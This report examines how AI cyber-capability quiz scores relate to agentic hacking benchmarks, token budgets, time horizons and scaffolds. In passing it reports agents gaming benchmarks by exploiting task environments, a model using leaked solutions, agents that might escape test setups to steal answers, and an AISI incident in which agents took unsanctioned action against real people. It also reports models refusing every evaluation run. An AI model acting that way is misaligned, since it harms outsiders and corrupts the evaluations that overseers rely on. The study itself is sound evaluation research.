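The Shanghai AI Laboratory's results are much more favourable to quizzes. The July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* covers 18 models. It tests three of them both with and without a "thinking" mode, which lets the model reason before it answers, so there are 21 settings in all. For each setting, it reports scores on CyberMetric, SecEval and two other question sets, along with results on Cybench and an early version of PACEbench. On Cybench, the agent had one run per task, with up to 30 messages and three chances to submit a flag. On PACEbench, it had up to five attempts of 150 steps.

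CyberMetric's rank correlation is 0.80 with Cybench and 0.67 with PACEbench. For SecEval, the correlations are 0.73 and 0.71. These would be high for most entrance exams. Someone who knew only two models' quiz scores would usually do much better than chance at guessing which model would capture more flags.

But the quizzes' security content doesn't seem to be the reason they predict hacking performance. OpsEval, a question set about running computer systems rather than attacking them, correlates with Cybench at 0.85, higher than either security quiz. SecBench, a large collection of security questions in English and Chinese, correlates at only 0.63. This fits the suspicion that a general ability underlies most capability scores. The 2025 edition ranges from a model with 7 billion parameters to the leading commercial systems of the time, and across such a wide range almost any test of competence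 will rank the models roughly correctly. The February 2026 edition also reports a strong link between general reasoning and success on Cybench.

The prediction gets much worse when the quiz scores are close together. Four settings scored exactly 88.8 per cent on CyberMetric:

| Setting | CyberMetric (%) | Cybench (%) | PACEbench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.8 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
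| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.8 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 88.8 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.8 | 20.0 | 26.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash solved eight times as many Cybench tasks as either Llama model with the same quiz score. Nine of the 21 settings scored between 88 and 89 per cent on CyberMetric, and among those nine the correlation between CyberMetric and Cybench scores is −0.05. A test can't predict much among models that score almost the same on it, a problem psychometricians call restriction of range. Restriction of range also explains most of the conflict with Meta's results, since Meta compared four capable models from the same part of the market. Developers usually make the same kind of comparison when they want to know whether a new model is more dangerous than their rivals' models.

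Three models appear twice, once with thinking mode on and once with it off, which comes close to a controlled experiment because nothing else changes. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B's SecEval score fell from 68.3 to 63.2, but its Cybench score rose from zero to 5 per cent. Qwen3-32B's CyberMetric score barely moved, from 88.8 to 88.4, while its Cybench score rose from 5 to 17.5 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Cybench score rose only from 20 to 22.5 per cent, and its PACEbench score was 41.7 in both modes. A model's score on security questions in one mode can therefore be a poor guide to how it performs as an agent in the other.

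A quiz may also be a poor way to decide which models need further testing. Mistral Small 3.1 had the lowest CyberMetric score, 74.5 per cent, 8.5 points below the next lowest. It still scored 6.7 on PACEbench, whereas eleven settings with better quiz results scored zero. The difference between 6.7 and zero is at most a task or two, so this may be luck. But a CyberMetric threshold of 80 per cent would have exempted Mistral Small from further testing while requiring it for all eleven settings that scored zero.

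### Knowledge scores beside contest results

CAIBench is by employees of Alias Robotics, a company that builds both a hacking scaffold called CAI and models to run in it. The benchmark combines question sets, CTF tasks, small cyber ranges and attack-and-defence contests. Its main finding is that models had a success rate of about 70 per cent on knowledge questions but 20 to 40 per cent in the contests. The paper presents this gap as evidence that knowing about cybersecurity does not imply being able to attack or defend.

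In these contests, two teams of agents receive identical vulnerable machines. For 20 minutes, each team attacks the other's machine while repairing its own and keeping it running. The 20 to 40 per cent appears to be the share of machines that a model won outright. Against alias1, one of Alias Robotics' own models, GPT-5 won four of ten machines, lost two and tied four. This share depends on the opponent as well as the model's skill. Even two perfect hackers would tie or split the wins, so a low share doesn't show a lack of skill.

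Even if the scales were comparable, a gap between two average scores would not show whether the scores are correlated. Most learners may find the practical driving test harder than the theory test, yet theory marks could still predict who passes the practical test. Measuring the correlation requires both scores for the same models. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues give SecEval and Cybench results for four models, and the rank correlation between them is exactly zero. With four models, that is about as uninformative as Meta's −0.95.

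Alias0 scored 78 per cent on SecEval and alias1, which has stronger reasoning, scored 72 per cent, but alias1 solved 31 per cent of the Cybench tasks and alias0 only 14 per cent. CyberMetric scores barely distinguished between the five models tested, which all scored between 87 and 89 per cent, although those with Cybench results solved between 10 and 31 per cent of the Cybench tasks.

CAIBench also claims that the right pairing of model and scaffold can improve contest results by up to 2.6 times. The figure comes from matches between alias1 in the CAI scaffold and four rival pairings, such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code. It compares CAI's best scores over four matches with the scores of rivals that played one match each. The matches used only the two easiest of the ten machines. Both the model and the scaffold changed between pairings, so the result can't show how much either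 contributed. Averaged over the matches, alias1 in CAI took 69.6 per cent of the points and the next best pairings took 42.6 per cent, a ratio of about 1.6.

Liu and colleagues also tested CAI, comparing it with their own scaffold and using Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both. Their scaffold scored 65 per cent higher. Each team has found its own scaffold to be better, so it would be good for a team with no stake in either to repeat the comparison.

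### Chained attacks, firewalls and whole networks

Liu and colleagues ran seven models on the full PACEbench, with five attempts at each task. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved seven of the 17 tasks in which a single machine had a single known flaw. Results got worse as the surroundings became more realistic. Several models could exploit one flaw when the vulnerable machine stood alone, but none could when the same machine was among harmless ones. In one of the chained tasks, the agents broke into the outermost server but got no further. All seven models scored zero against the three firewalls.

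This test uses a demanding defended target. The firewalls were current releases with no publicly known weaknesses, so an agent would have had to discover a new one to get through. Because every model scored zero, the results also can't show which is closest to succeeding. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the zeros are a baseline rather than a measure of what the best agents can do now.

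DeepSeek-R1 is a good example of a model with knowledge that it couldn't use as an agent. In the Shanghai tables, one release tied for first on CyberMetric and came first on Cybench. In Liu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 (possibly a different release) exploited no flaws. They attribute the poor results of the freely downloadable models partly to limited context, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Long attacks produce long histories, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models often ran out of room and stopped, a weakness that multiple-choice questions are too short to reveal.

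The finding that agents can't complete a chained attack no longer holds for the strongest models, according to AISI's tests in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step range, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. It did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI points out that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of that range, so the failure is only weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

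According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, by May Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones. Mythos Preview's rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, since there were only ten attempts each time, but the first completions of Cooling Tower are harder to dismiss.

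Quiz scores had little room to reflect this progress. The best CyberMetric score in the Shanghai tables was already 94.6 per cent in July 2025, when no model there could finish a chained attack, so later models could improve on it by at most 5.4 points. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. A correlation estimated from the models of 2025 may well not hold for models that all score near the top of the quiz but are still improving as agents.

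CTF tasks and ranges can also give different results. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level CTF tasks, but its success rate on a whole network that same month was 30 per cent. Those percentages come from unlike tests, so AISI's work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, offers a more useful comparison. One such model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, which test specific skills, but only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on its ranges. It was four months behind the leaders on the narrow tasks and seven months behind on the ranges. Judging it by the narrow tasks alone would have understated how far it trailed the best models at sustaining a long attack.

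### How well exercises stand in for real attacks

The exercises used so far to check the quizzes are also tests, with faults of their own. AISI says its ranges are easier than real networks because they have no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents aren't penalized for actions that would normally trigger an alert. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has been given access, and says it can't be sure about well-defended ones.

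The absence of defenders probably inflates every model's results, but it could also change the ranking. An agent that tries hundreds of things in quick succession might do better on an unguarded range than one that makes a few careful moves, yet be thrown out of a real network within minutes. A range where alarms have no consequences would not reveal this. AISI plans to build ranges with monitoring and real-time response, partly because it expects undefended ranges to become so easy that they no longer separate the best models.

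*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) discusses faults in the tests themselves, including contamination, which happens when a model has seen the solutions in training or can look them up during the test. Published competition tasks are especially exposed because people write up how they solved them, and NIST's evaluators caught GPT-5 using such material on Cybench. PACEbench creates a new flag for each successful attack so that an agent can't recite a memorized one, but the agent can still recall the method because the vulnerabilities are public.

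Security tasks also go out of date quickly. Vendors patch the flaws, new kinds appear, and solutions to the old tasks accumulate online. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that researchers spent over a decade testing intrusion detectors on data from the early 1990s that was obsolete within two years. They compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods has to change as people buy different things. Changing the tasks makes scores harder to compare, so they suggest keeping a stable set for tracking models over time alongside a set that testers continually refresh.

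The grader may also be wrong. In a hypothetical example, an agent writes a small program to test some software for bugs, but the program crashes because of a bug of its own. The grader checks only whether something crashed, so it records a successful discovery. An agent is less likely to get a flag by accident than to cause a crash by accident.

Security tests also measure the very skill needed to cheat on them. An agent that is good at breaking into computers may find it easier to break into the machine that holds the answers. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite an audit in which agents could exploit every task on benchmarks including SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. Those benchmarks test programming and command-line work, so the audit is only indirect evidence about security benchmarks. To catch such cheating, Abdelnabi and colleagues propose planting secret values where an honest agent would never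 look and throwing out the score of any agent that reproduces one.

A score obtained by cheating may still be relevant to a risk assessment. An agent that escapes its test environment to steal an answer hasn't shown that it can solve the task, but it has shown that it can escape, which may well be worse. Its score therefore doesn't measure its ability to do the task, and may understate the danger it poses. Testers could find out whether an agent solved the task or stole the answer by reading the logs, but not from the total score.

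The overall direction of the error is hard to guess. Leaked answers, lenient graders and the lack of defenders make agents look more dangerous than they are, while short time limits, basic scaffolds and refusals make them look safer. These errors may not cancel out, and their sizes may differ between models.

Testing agents on real systems can reduce the guesswork, much as companies pay human hackers to report flaws. Abdelnabi and colleagues call this live evaluation, and acknowledge that it is less safe and makes results hard to reproduce. AISI tried a cautious version over two weeks, when its staff used several leading models to look for misconfigurations in a staging copy of its own research platform. They found and fixed several real problems, which is decent evidence that some of the skill carries over to systems that weren't built as puzzles. But the staff were working on their own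 platform and wanted the models to succeed, whereas an outside attacker would face a company trying to stop the attack.

More realistic tests are also more hazardous. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation in July 2026 in which the agents had open internet access and some safety filters were off. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems and found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

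## How repeated steps, feedback and computing budget change success

An agent breaking into a network has to get many steps right in a row. Claude Mythos Preview needed 32 steps to finish The Last Ones. A quiz measures how often a model gets one thing right, so its score can be far from the model's chance of completing a long series of steps.

### From one step to twenty

Suppose a task has n necessary steps, and an agent completes each one with probability p, regardless of how the others went. The agent then completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. A model with p = 0.90 and a model with p = 0.97 would score seven percentage points apart on a test that measured single steps perfectly, but over 20 steps the first would finish the task 12 per cent of the time and the second 54 per cent of the time.

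Agents can also correct themselves. If an agent notices every failed step and retries it once, it fails a step only when both tries fail, which has probability (1 − p)². Its chance of finishing the task is then (1 − (1 − p)²)ⁿ.

| Success per step | Finishes 20 steps, no retries | Finishes 20 steps, one retry per failed step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% | 82% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 95% |
| 0.97 | 54% | 98% |

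A model with p = 0.95 would rank above one with p = 0.90 on a quiz. But if the first model never detects its mistakes and the second always does, the first finishes the task 36 per cent of the time and the second 82 per cent.

These figures assume that failures are independent. In practice, an agent that understands a system will probably get most steps right, and one that doesn't will keep getting stuck. Suppose half of an agent's tasks involve familiar systems, with p = 0.99, and half involve unfamiliar ones, with p = 0.81. Its average p is still 0.90, but it finishes 82 per cent of the familiar tasks and about 1 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, or 42 per cent overall. The formula gives only 12 per cent when applied to the average.

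Retries are less useful when the same problem can make both tries fail. An agent that failed because it misunderstood the software, for example, will probably fail again. If the retry works only 30 per cent of the time, the 82 per cent success rate in the table falls to 23 per cent.

The agent also has to detect the failure. A rejected password produces an error message, but a network scan that misses a machine produces a list that looks complete. If the agent with p = 0.90 notices only half its failures, it finishes 32 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the more accurate model that never recovers.

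A failed step can also do lasting damage, for example by crashing the target or locking an account. If one failure in five ends the attack and the agent notices and retries the others, it finishes 57 per cent of the time. Test tasks are often more forgiving than this. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, acknowledging that very few of its tasks punish mistakes. Success rates on such tasks may include recoveries that wouldn't be possible on a real network.

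### Repeating the whole attack

An attacker can also start over. An attack that works 5 per cent of the time will probably fail if a tester tries it once, but it has a 64 per cent chance of working at least once in 20 independent attempts, by the pass@k formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The same 5 per cent average could come from an agent that always succeeds against one target in twenty and never succeeds against the others. Retrying would not help that agent. Real agents seem to fall in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, an agent would solve 98 per cent of the tasks at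 least once in six runs, but with GPT-5's pattern the figure is about two-thirds.

Whether an attacker can use repeated attempts depends largely on where the attempts happen. An attacker who has copied an encrypted password file can keep guessing passwords on their own computer for as long as they like, and one who wants to get past a common brand of firewall can buy one and practise on it.

On the victim's live system, a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has probability d of ending the attack but otherwise leaves the attacker free to try again. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance of ever succeeding is only p / (p + (1 − p)d). If p is 5 per cent, that chance is 84 per cent when the defenders catch one failure in a hundred, 21 per cent when they catch one in five, and under 10 per cent when they catch half.

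But detection at one company doesn't necessarily protect the next. A criminal who doesn't care which company he robs can try 20 companies once each, and his chance of getting into at least one is again 64 per cent if the attempts are independent. The attempts might not be independent, because the companies may share warnings or use the same defence.

### What AISI found when it raised the budget

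Longer runs give an agent more chances to explore, notice mistakes and retry. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, measured how much this helps. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task. The study counts it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

The main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic's Claude Opus line and three from OpenAI's GPT-5 line. They attempted tasks from five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line work), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), FrontierMath, HealthBench (medical conversations) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions). McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's results for ten models on 71 CTF tasks and for five models on The Last Ones. The study covers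 twelve models in total.

In the main experiment, every agent ran in the same simple reason-and-act scaffold. When an agent's history grew long, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model. An agent could submit up to 999 answers in a run. It learned whether each answer was right in half of the runs, and only that the answer had been saved in the other half. A run ended early if the agent gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

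The table compares the highest budget in common use on each benchmark with the study's cap. The last column, calculated from the other three, shows the average gain for each tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
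| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Relative to the increase in budget, TerminalBench scores climbed faster than those on Humanity's Last Exam. They appear to level off because the budget rose by only about a third. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench nearly levelled off. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, since the study used only twelve of its problems and the gain varied widely between models.

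AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25 per cent on the same two software benchmarks, measured from a starting budget of 1 million tokens. Testers usually have larger budgets and would already have seen some of that gain, which explains the apparent contradiction.

On the CTF tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as improving if its score is rising by at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, found that about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks could be solved only with 10 to 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently because it could not complete the later steps,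 and Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score.

AISI explains the differences by saying that more computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. An agent giving medical advice cannot check its work this way, and on HealthBench every model's score levelled off within the usual budget.

The two feedback conditions test this idea fairly directly. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to resubmit added 25.2 points when agents learned whether they were right and 9.3 when they didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically significant difference.

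McFadyen and colleagues scored even the agents without feedback generously, counting a run as successful if any of its answers was right. When they counted only the first answer or only the last, scores fell on most benchmarks. The runs with feedback are probably the better guide to hacking, because an attacker can often tell whether an exploit worked by checking whether it opened a session on the target machine.

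Someone with a fixed budget must also choose between one long run and several short ones. Splitting the full budget between ten runs raised the share of tasks solved at least once from 42 to 61 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting helped only above about 23 million tokens, because shorter runs ended before the agent had made much progress. The pass@k formula does not account for this because it assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success however many there are, while splitting a fixed budget into more attempts makes each one less likely to succeed. Some of the newest models did worse with a split budget.

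An agent can do best when its computing budget is split into a few sessions. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a paper on long-running agents, three sessions beat both one long session and ten short ones on a shape-packing puzzle with a total budget of 100 million tokens. The same paper reports that after an agent's history had been condensed a few times, the agent improved no faster than it would have by making repeated independent attempts and keeping the best result. Expert human contestants improved faster than that on programming contest problems, so current agents seem to learn less from a long attempt than people do.

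### When a failure only means "not yet"

When an agent's run fails because it reached its token limit, we know only that the agent hadn't succeeded yet. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Similarly, if a medical trial ends after five years, the doctors know that the surviving patients will live for more than five years after joining, but not how much more. Recording the agent's result as "cannot do the task" assumes that no token budget would have been enough.

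Some of those runs would never have succeeded at any budget, so it matters why each one stopped. On TerminalBench with feedback, 13 per cent of runs used up their tokens and 21 per cent ended because the model kept repeating itself. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figures were 0.3 per cent and 31 per cent. More tokens might therefore turn a fair number of the TerminalBench failures into successes, but they would help little on SWE-Bench Pro unless the tester also stopped the agent from repeating itself.

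Fixed token budgets cut off the longest tasks first. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow as a power of the time a skilled person needs, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person 60 times as long would need roughly 18 to 60 times as many tokens, although individual tasks vary a lot around this trend. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could finish it.

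Readers often can't tell whether a published score has this problem. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that report results on their benchmarks, including developers' announcements, research papers and leaderboards. Forty-two gave no token limit, and 28 didn't state how many answers the agent could submit.

A fixed budget can also hide progress between models. On AISI's CTF tasks, newer models solved more tasks, solved them more consistently and used fewer tokens. The gains in what they could solve at all were largest on the hardest tasks, where a low budget is also most likely to end a run too soon.

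### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to put success on long tasks on a single scale. METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks and uses their successful completion times as a measure of length. It then fits a curve to each agent's results, in which the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(log H − log t)))

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half, so H is the 50 per cent time horizon. H measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they usually finish faster than people.

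The estimates for the strongest models have become very uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where its abilities end. The suite METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, only 31 of which take a person eight hours or more.

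Small decisions in the analysis now visibly affect the results too. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, and the correction cut the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to a fifth. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Success is more clear-cut in hacking,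 but choosing a victim or deciding whether a network is worth the risk also takes judgement.

Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not be equally difficult to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

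A long 50 per cent horizon also shows little about whether an agent can do tasks that it must get right first time. If an agent had the same small chance of a fatal mistake for every minute a task takes a human, its success rate on a task of length t would be 2^(−t/H), where H is its 50 per cent horizon. This is the pⁿ formula with minutes as steps. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would then succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about five hours, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of 14 minutes or less. GPT-5 doesn't fit this model well, because it reliably succeeds on some tasks and reliably fails on others. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

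Horizons and the estimated speed of progress also depend on the budget. For the strongest models, AISI's 80 per cent horizon on narrow cyber tasks rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. AISI's published doubling time of 4.7 months came from tests with the lower budget. For models released over the past year, AISI finds that the trend is about 60 per cent steeper with the higher budget.

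Results from real work suggest a much shorter horizon than the benchmarks do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that Google and OpenAI have released about their staff's use of AI to calculate that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, so it isn't a direct measurement.

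Part of the gap arises because METR's human testers are new to each task and take longer than someone who knows the project. This may matter less for hacking, since an intruder is also new to the network.

### What a success costs

A test with a very large budget shows what an agent can do for someone willing to pay for it. In AISI's tests with Irregular, AISI runs capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a $10 run succeeds 5 per cent of the time, each success costs $200 on average.

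The cost per success tends to fall and then rise as the budget grows. With a very small budget, almost nothing succeeds. With a very large one, most of the extra money goes on runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve. AISI suggests that testers look for the budget between these extremes where the cost per success is lowest, though that budget may be too small for hard tasks that need more tokens.

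Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested how much agents can do with small budgets. They ran each model three times on a 39-task version of Cybench, usually with a cap of $2.10 per run, then calculated what it would have solved with a cap of $0.80. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 55.6 per cent of the tasks within the lower cap and 74.4 per cent within the higher one. DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap model that anyone can download, went from 76.1 to 86.3 per cent. GPT-5.5 solved 91.5 per cent for under $0.80, so it had little room to improve with a larger budget.

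Kassianik and colleagues report a cost of $1.16 per solved task for GPT-5.5 and $1.45 for DeepSeek v4 Flash. They seem to have divided the total bill for all three runs by the average number of tasks solved per run, because some models' bills exceed the most a single 39-task run could cost under the cap. If so, each success would cost about a third as much by Irregular's definition, or $0.39 for GPT-5.5 and $0.48 for DeepSeek.

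The later successes cost more than the earlier ones. Raising DeepSeek's cap from $0.80 to $2.10 added $18.45 to its bill and about 12 successful runs, or roughly $1.50 per extra success, compared with an average of $0.34 below the lower cap. Even $1.50 would not deter a criminal who hopes for a large ransom, so cost is unlikely to prevent an attack for tasks like these.

Some failures did not depend on the computing budget. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 Cybench runs before using any tools, so it would have scored zero at any budget. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 runs and solved 9.4 per cent of the tasks. After OpenAI verified the testers' account, it solved 87.2 per cent. The date and possibly the service behind the model had also changed, so verification may not explain the whole increase. Even so, the earlier score was a poor measure of what the model could do.

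Kassianik and colleagues also gave the models a defensive task: searching the security logs of a fictional company to work out how two attacks had happened. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 per cent. The extra money was often spent on more searches after the agent had missed the important clue. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with 603 tool calls, while DeepSeek made more than 4,400. But the questions are old and public, and GPT-5.5 could earn 54.9 per cent of the points from the question text alone, so the models may have answered some questions from memory.

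METR has tried to find the budget above which paying people is better value than paying for an agent. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, a project that volunteers had already improved 33-fold. METR's very uncertain estimate is that people would need to spend about $2,500 for each further 1 per cent of speed. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The budget above which people were better value ranged from zero to $3,300, depending on the model.

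## How much the scaffold changes a model's score

Changing the scaffold, rather than just the budget, can affect scores in three ways. Every model's score may rise or fall by a similar amount, which matters to anyone comparing a score with a fixed threshold. Some models may gain more than others and overtake them, which matters to a developer that judges its new model against its rivals, as Meta did. A model may also solve different tasks but get the same total score, which matters because an attacker can try more than one scaffold. A single percentage doesn't show which of these effects occurred.

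### Three scaffolds and five models

CAIBench's contests changed the model and the scaffold together. To separate their effects, Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in each of three scaffolds on the same questions, and publicly registered the predictions beforehand. GAIA is a benchmark of 466 questions for a general assistant. Answering them may involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. GAIA has little to do with hacking, but its questions need an agent, and a program checks the answers.

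The study used 139 questions, 53 from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next. Each model tried each question three times in each scaffold, which makes 6,255 planned attempts. The scaffolds were:

- ReAct, the simple reason-and-act loop.
- Planner-actor-rater, in which one model call writes a list of steps, another carries them out with tools, and a third either accepts the answer or sends it back for more work.
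- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without using any tools, then starts afresh with the plan and carries it out. Nothing checks the answer.

The same model played every role. The table shows the percentage of Level 2 attempts that produced the right answer. A software error cut some Claude attempts short. These count as wrong in the main figures and are excluded from the figures in brackets.

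| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 (50.7) | 22.5 (24.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 (74.4) | 59.7 (71.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 (83.7) | 65.5 (82.4) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

The difference is largest for Opus. It scored 28 points higher with planner-actor-rater than with ReAct if the interrupted attempts are left out, and 14 points higher if they count as wrong. Starace notes that the 28-point difference is close to the gap of about 30 points that other researchers found between light and heavy elicitation of one model on a programming benchmark.

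Excluding the interrupted attempts again, the five models' scores were on average 15 points higher with planner-actor-rater than with ReAct. But GPT-5.5 gained less than two points and Opus gained 28, so a tester couldn't convert ReAct scores into planner-actor-rater scores by adding 15 to each.

The order of the models also changed between scaffolds. With interrupted attempts left out, GPT-5.5 scored highest in ReAct, Opus in planner-actor-rater and Gemini in planner-then-executor. If those attempts count as wrong, the only change in order between scaffolds is that Gemini overtakes GPT-5.5 in planner-then-executor. Even the larger changes seen when they are left out could be partly luck. In planner-actor-rater, Opus's winning score of 83.7 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 76 to 91, which overlaps with GPT-5.5's interval of 70 to 85.

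Differences were mostly smaller on the easier questions. When interrupted attempts are counted as wrong, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 4 to 13 points for four of the models and 23 for Haiku. These gaps somewhat overstate the effect, because subtracting the lowest of three noisy scores from the highest gives a positive number even when the scaffolds are equally good. GPT-5.5's gap at Level 2 was 6 points, but no two of its scaffolds differed by a statistically significant amount.

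Starace predicted that the more structured planner-actor-rater scaffold would beat ReAct at Level 2. It clearly did for Haiku and Opus, but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5. Starace also predicted that planning ahead would help most on questions with documents attached. It did so for only one model at one level, and that result disappeared when interrupted attempts were excluded. This test was weak in any case because there were only 16 such questions.

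### Unequal tools, errors and disabled reasoning

The 28-point gap reflects differences in tools as well as loops. The ReAct agent had a web browser that it had to steer from page to page, while the other two scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. All three could run commands and Python code. Starace had planned to give every scaffold the same tools but left the standard ReAct version as it was.

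Planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor had identical tools, so comparing them is fairer. Opus's scores with the two scaffolds differed by only 1.3 points at Level 2, or 4.3 if interrupted attempts are counted as wrong. Nearly all of Opus's headline gap is therefore between ReAct, which had a browser, and the other scaffolds, which had search. We can't tell from the study how much of that difference is due to the tools.

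The design of the loop still mattered for some models. At Level 2, Haiku scored 20 to 26 points higher with planner-actor-rater, depending on how errors are counted, while Gemini scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor. Both differences are too large to be explained by the choice of questions. Haiku may have needed the rater to catch its mistakes, though the study did not test this.

The different tools also make it harder to interpret how the agents behaved. At Level 2, ReAct agents made 22 tool calls per attempt on average, compared with about nine for planner-actor-rater and six for planner-then-executor. ReAct may be a less efficient loop, or clicking through web pages may take more calls than searching.

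The software error casts more doubt on the size of the gap. When a Claude model failed to fetch a web page, Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that Anthropic's software library did not recognise, which ended the attempt. This happened in 314 attempts, all by Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. Another 34 Claude attempts failed for other reasons, such as overlong prompts or responses blocked by a content filter. Every Gemini and GPT-5.5 attempt finished.

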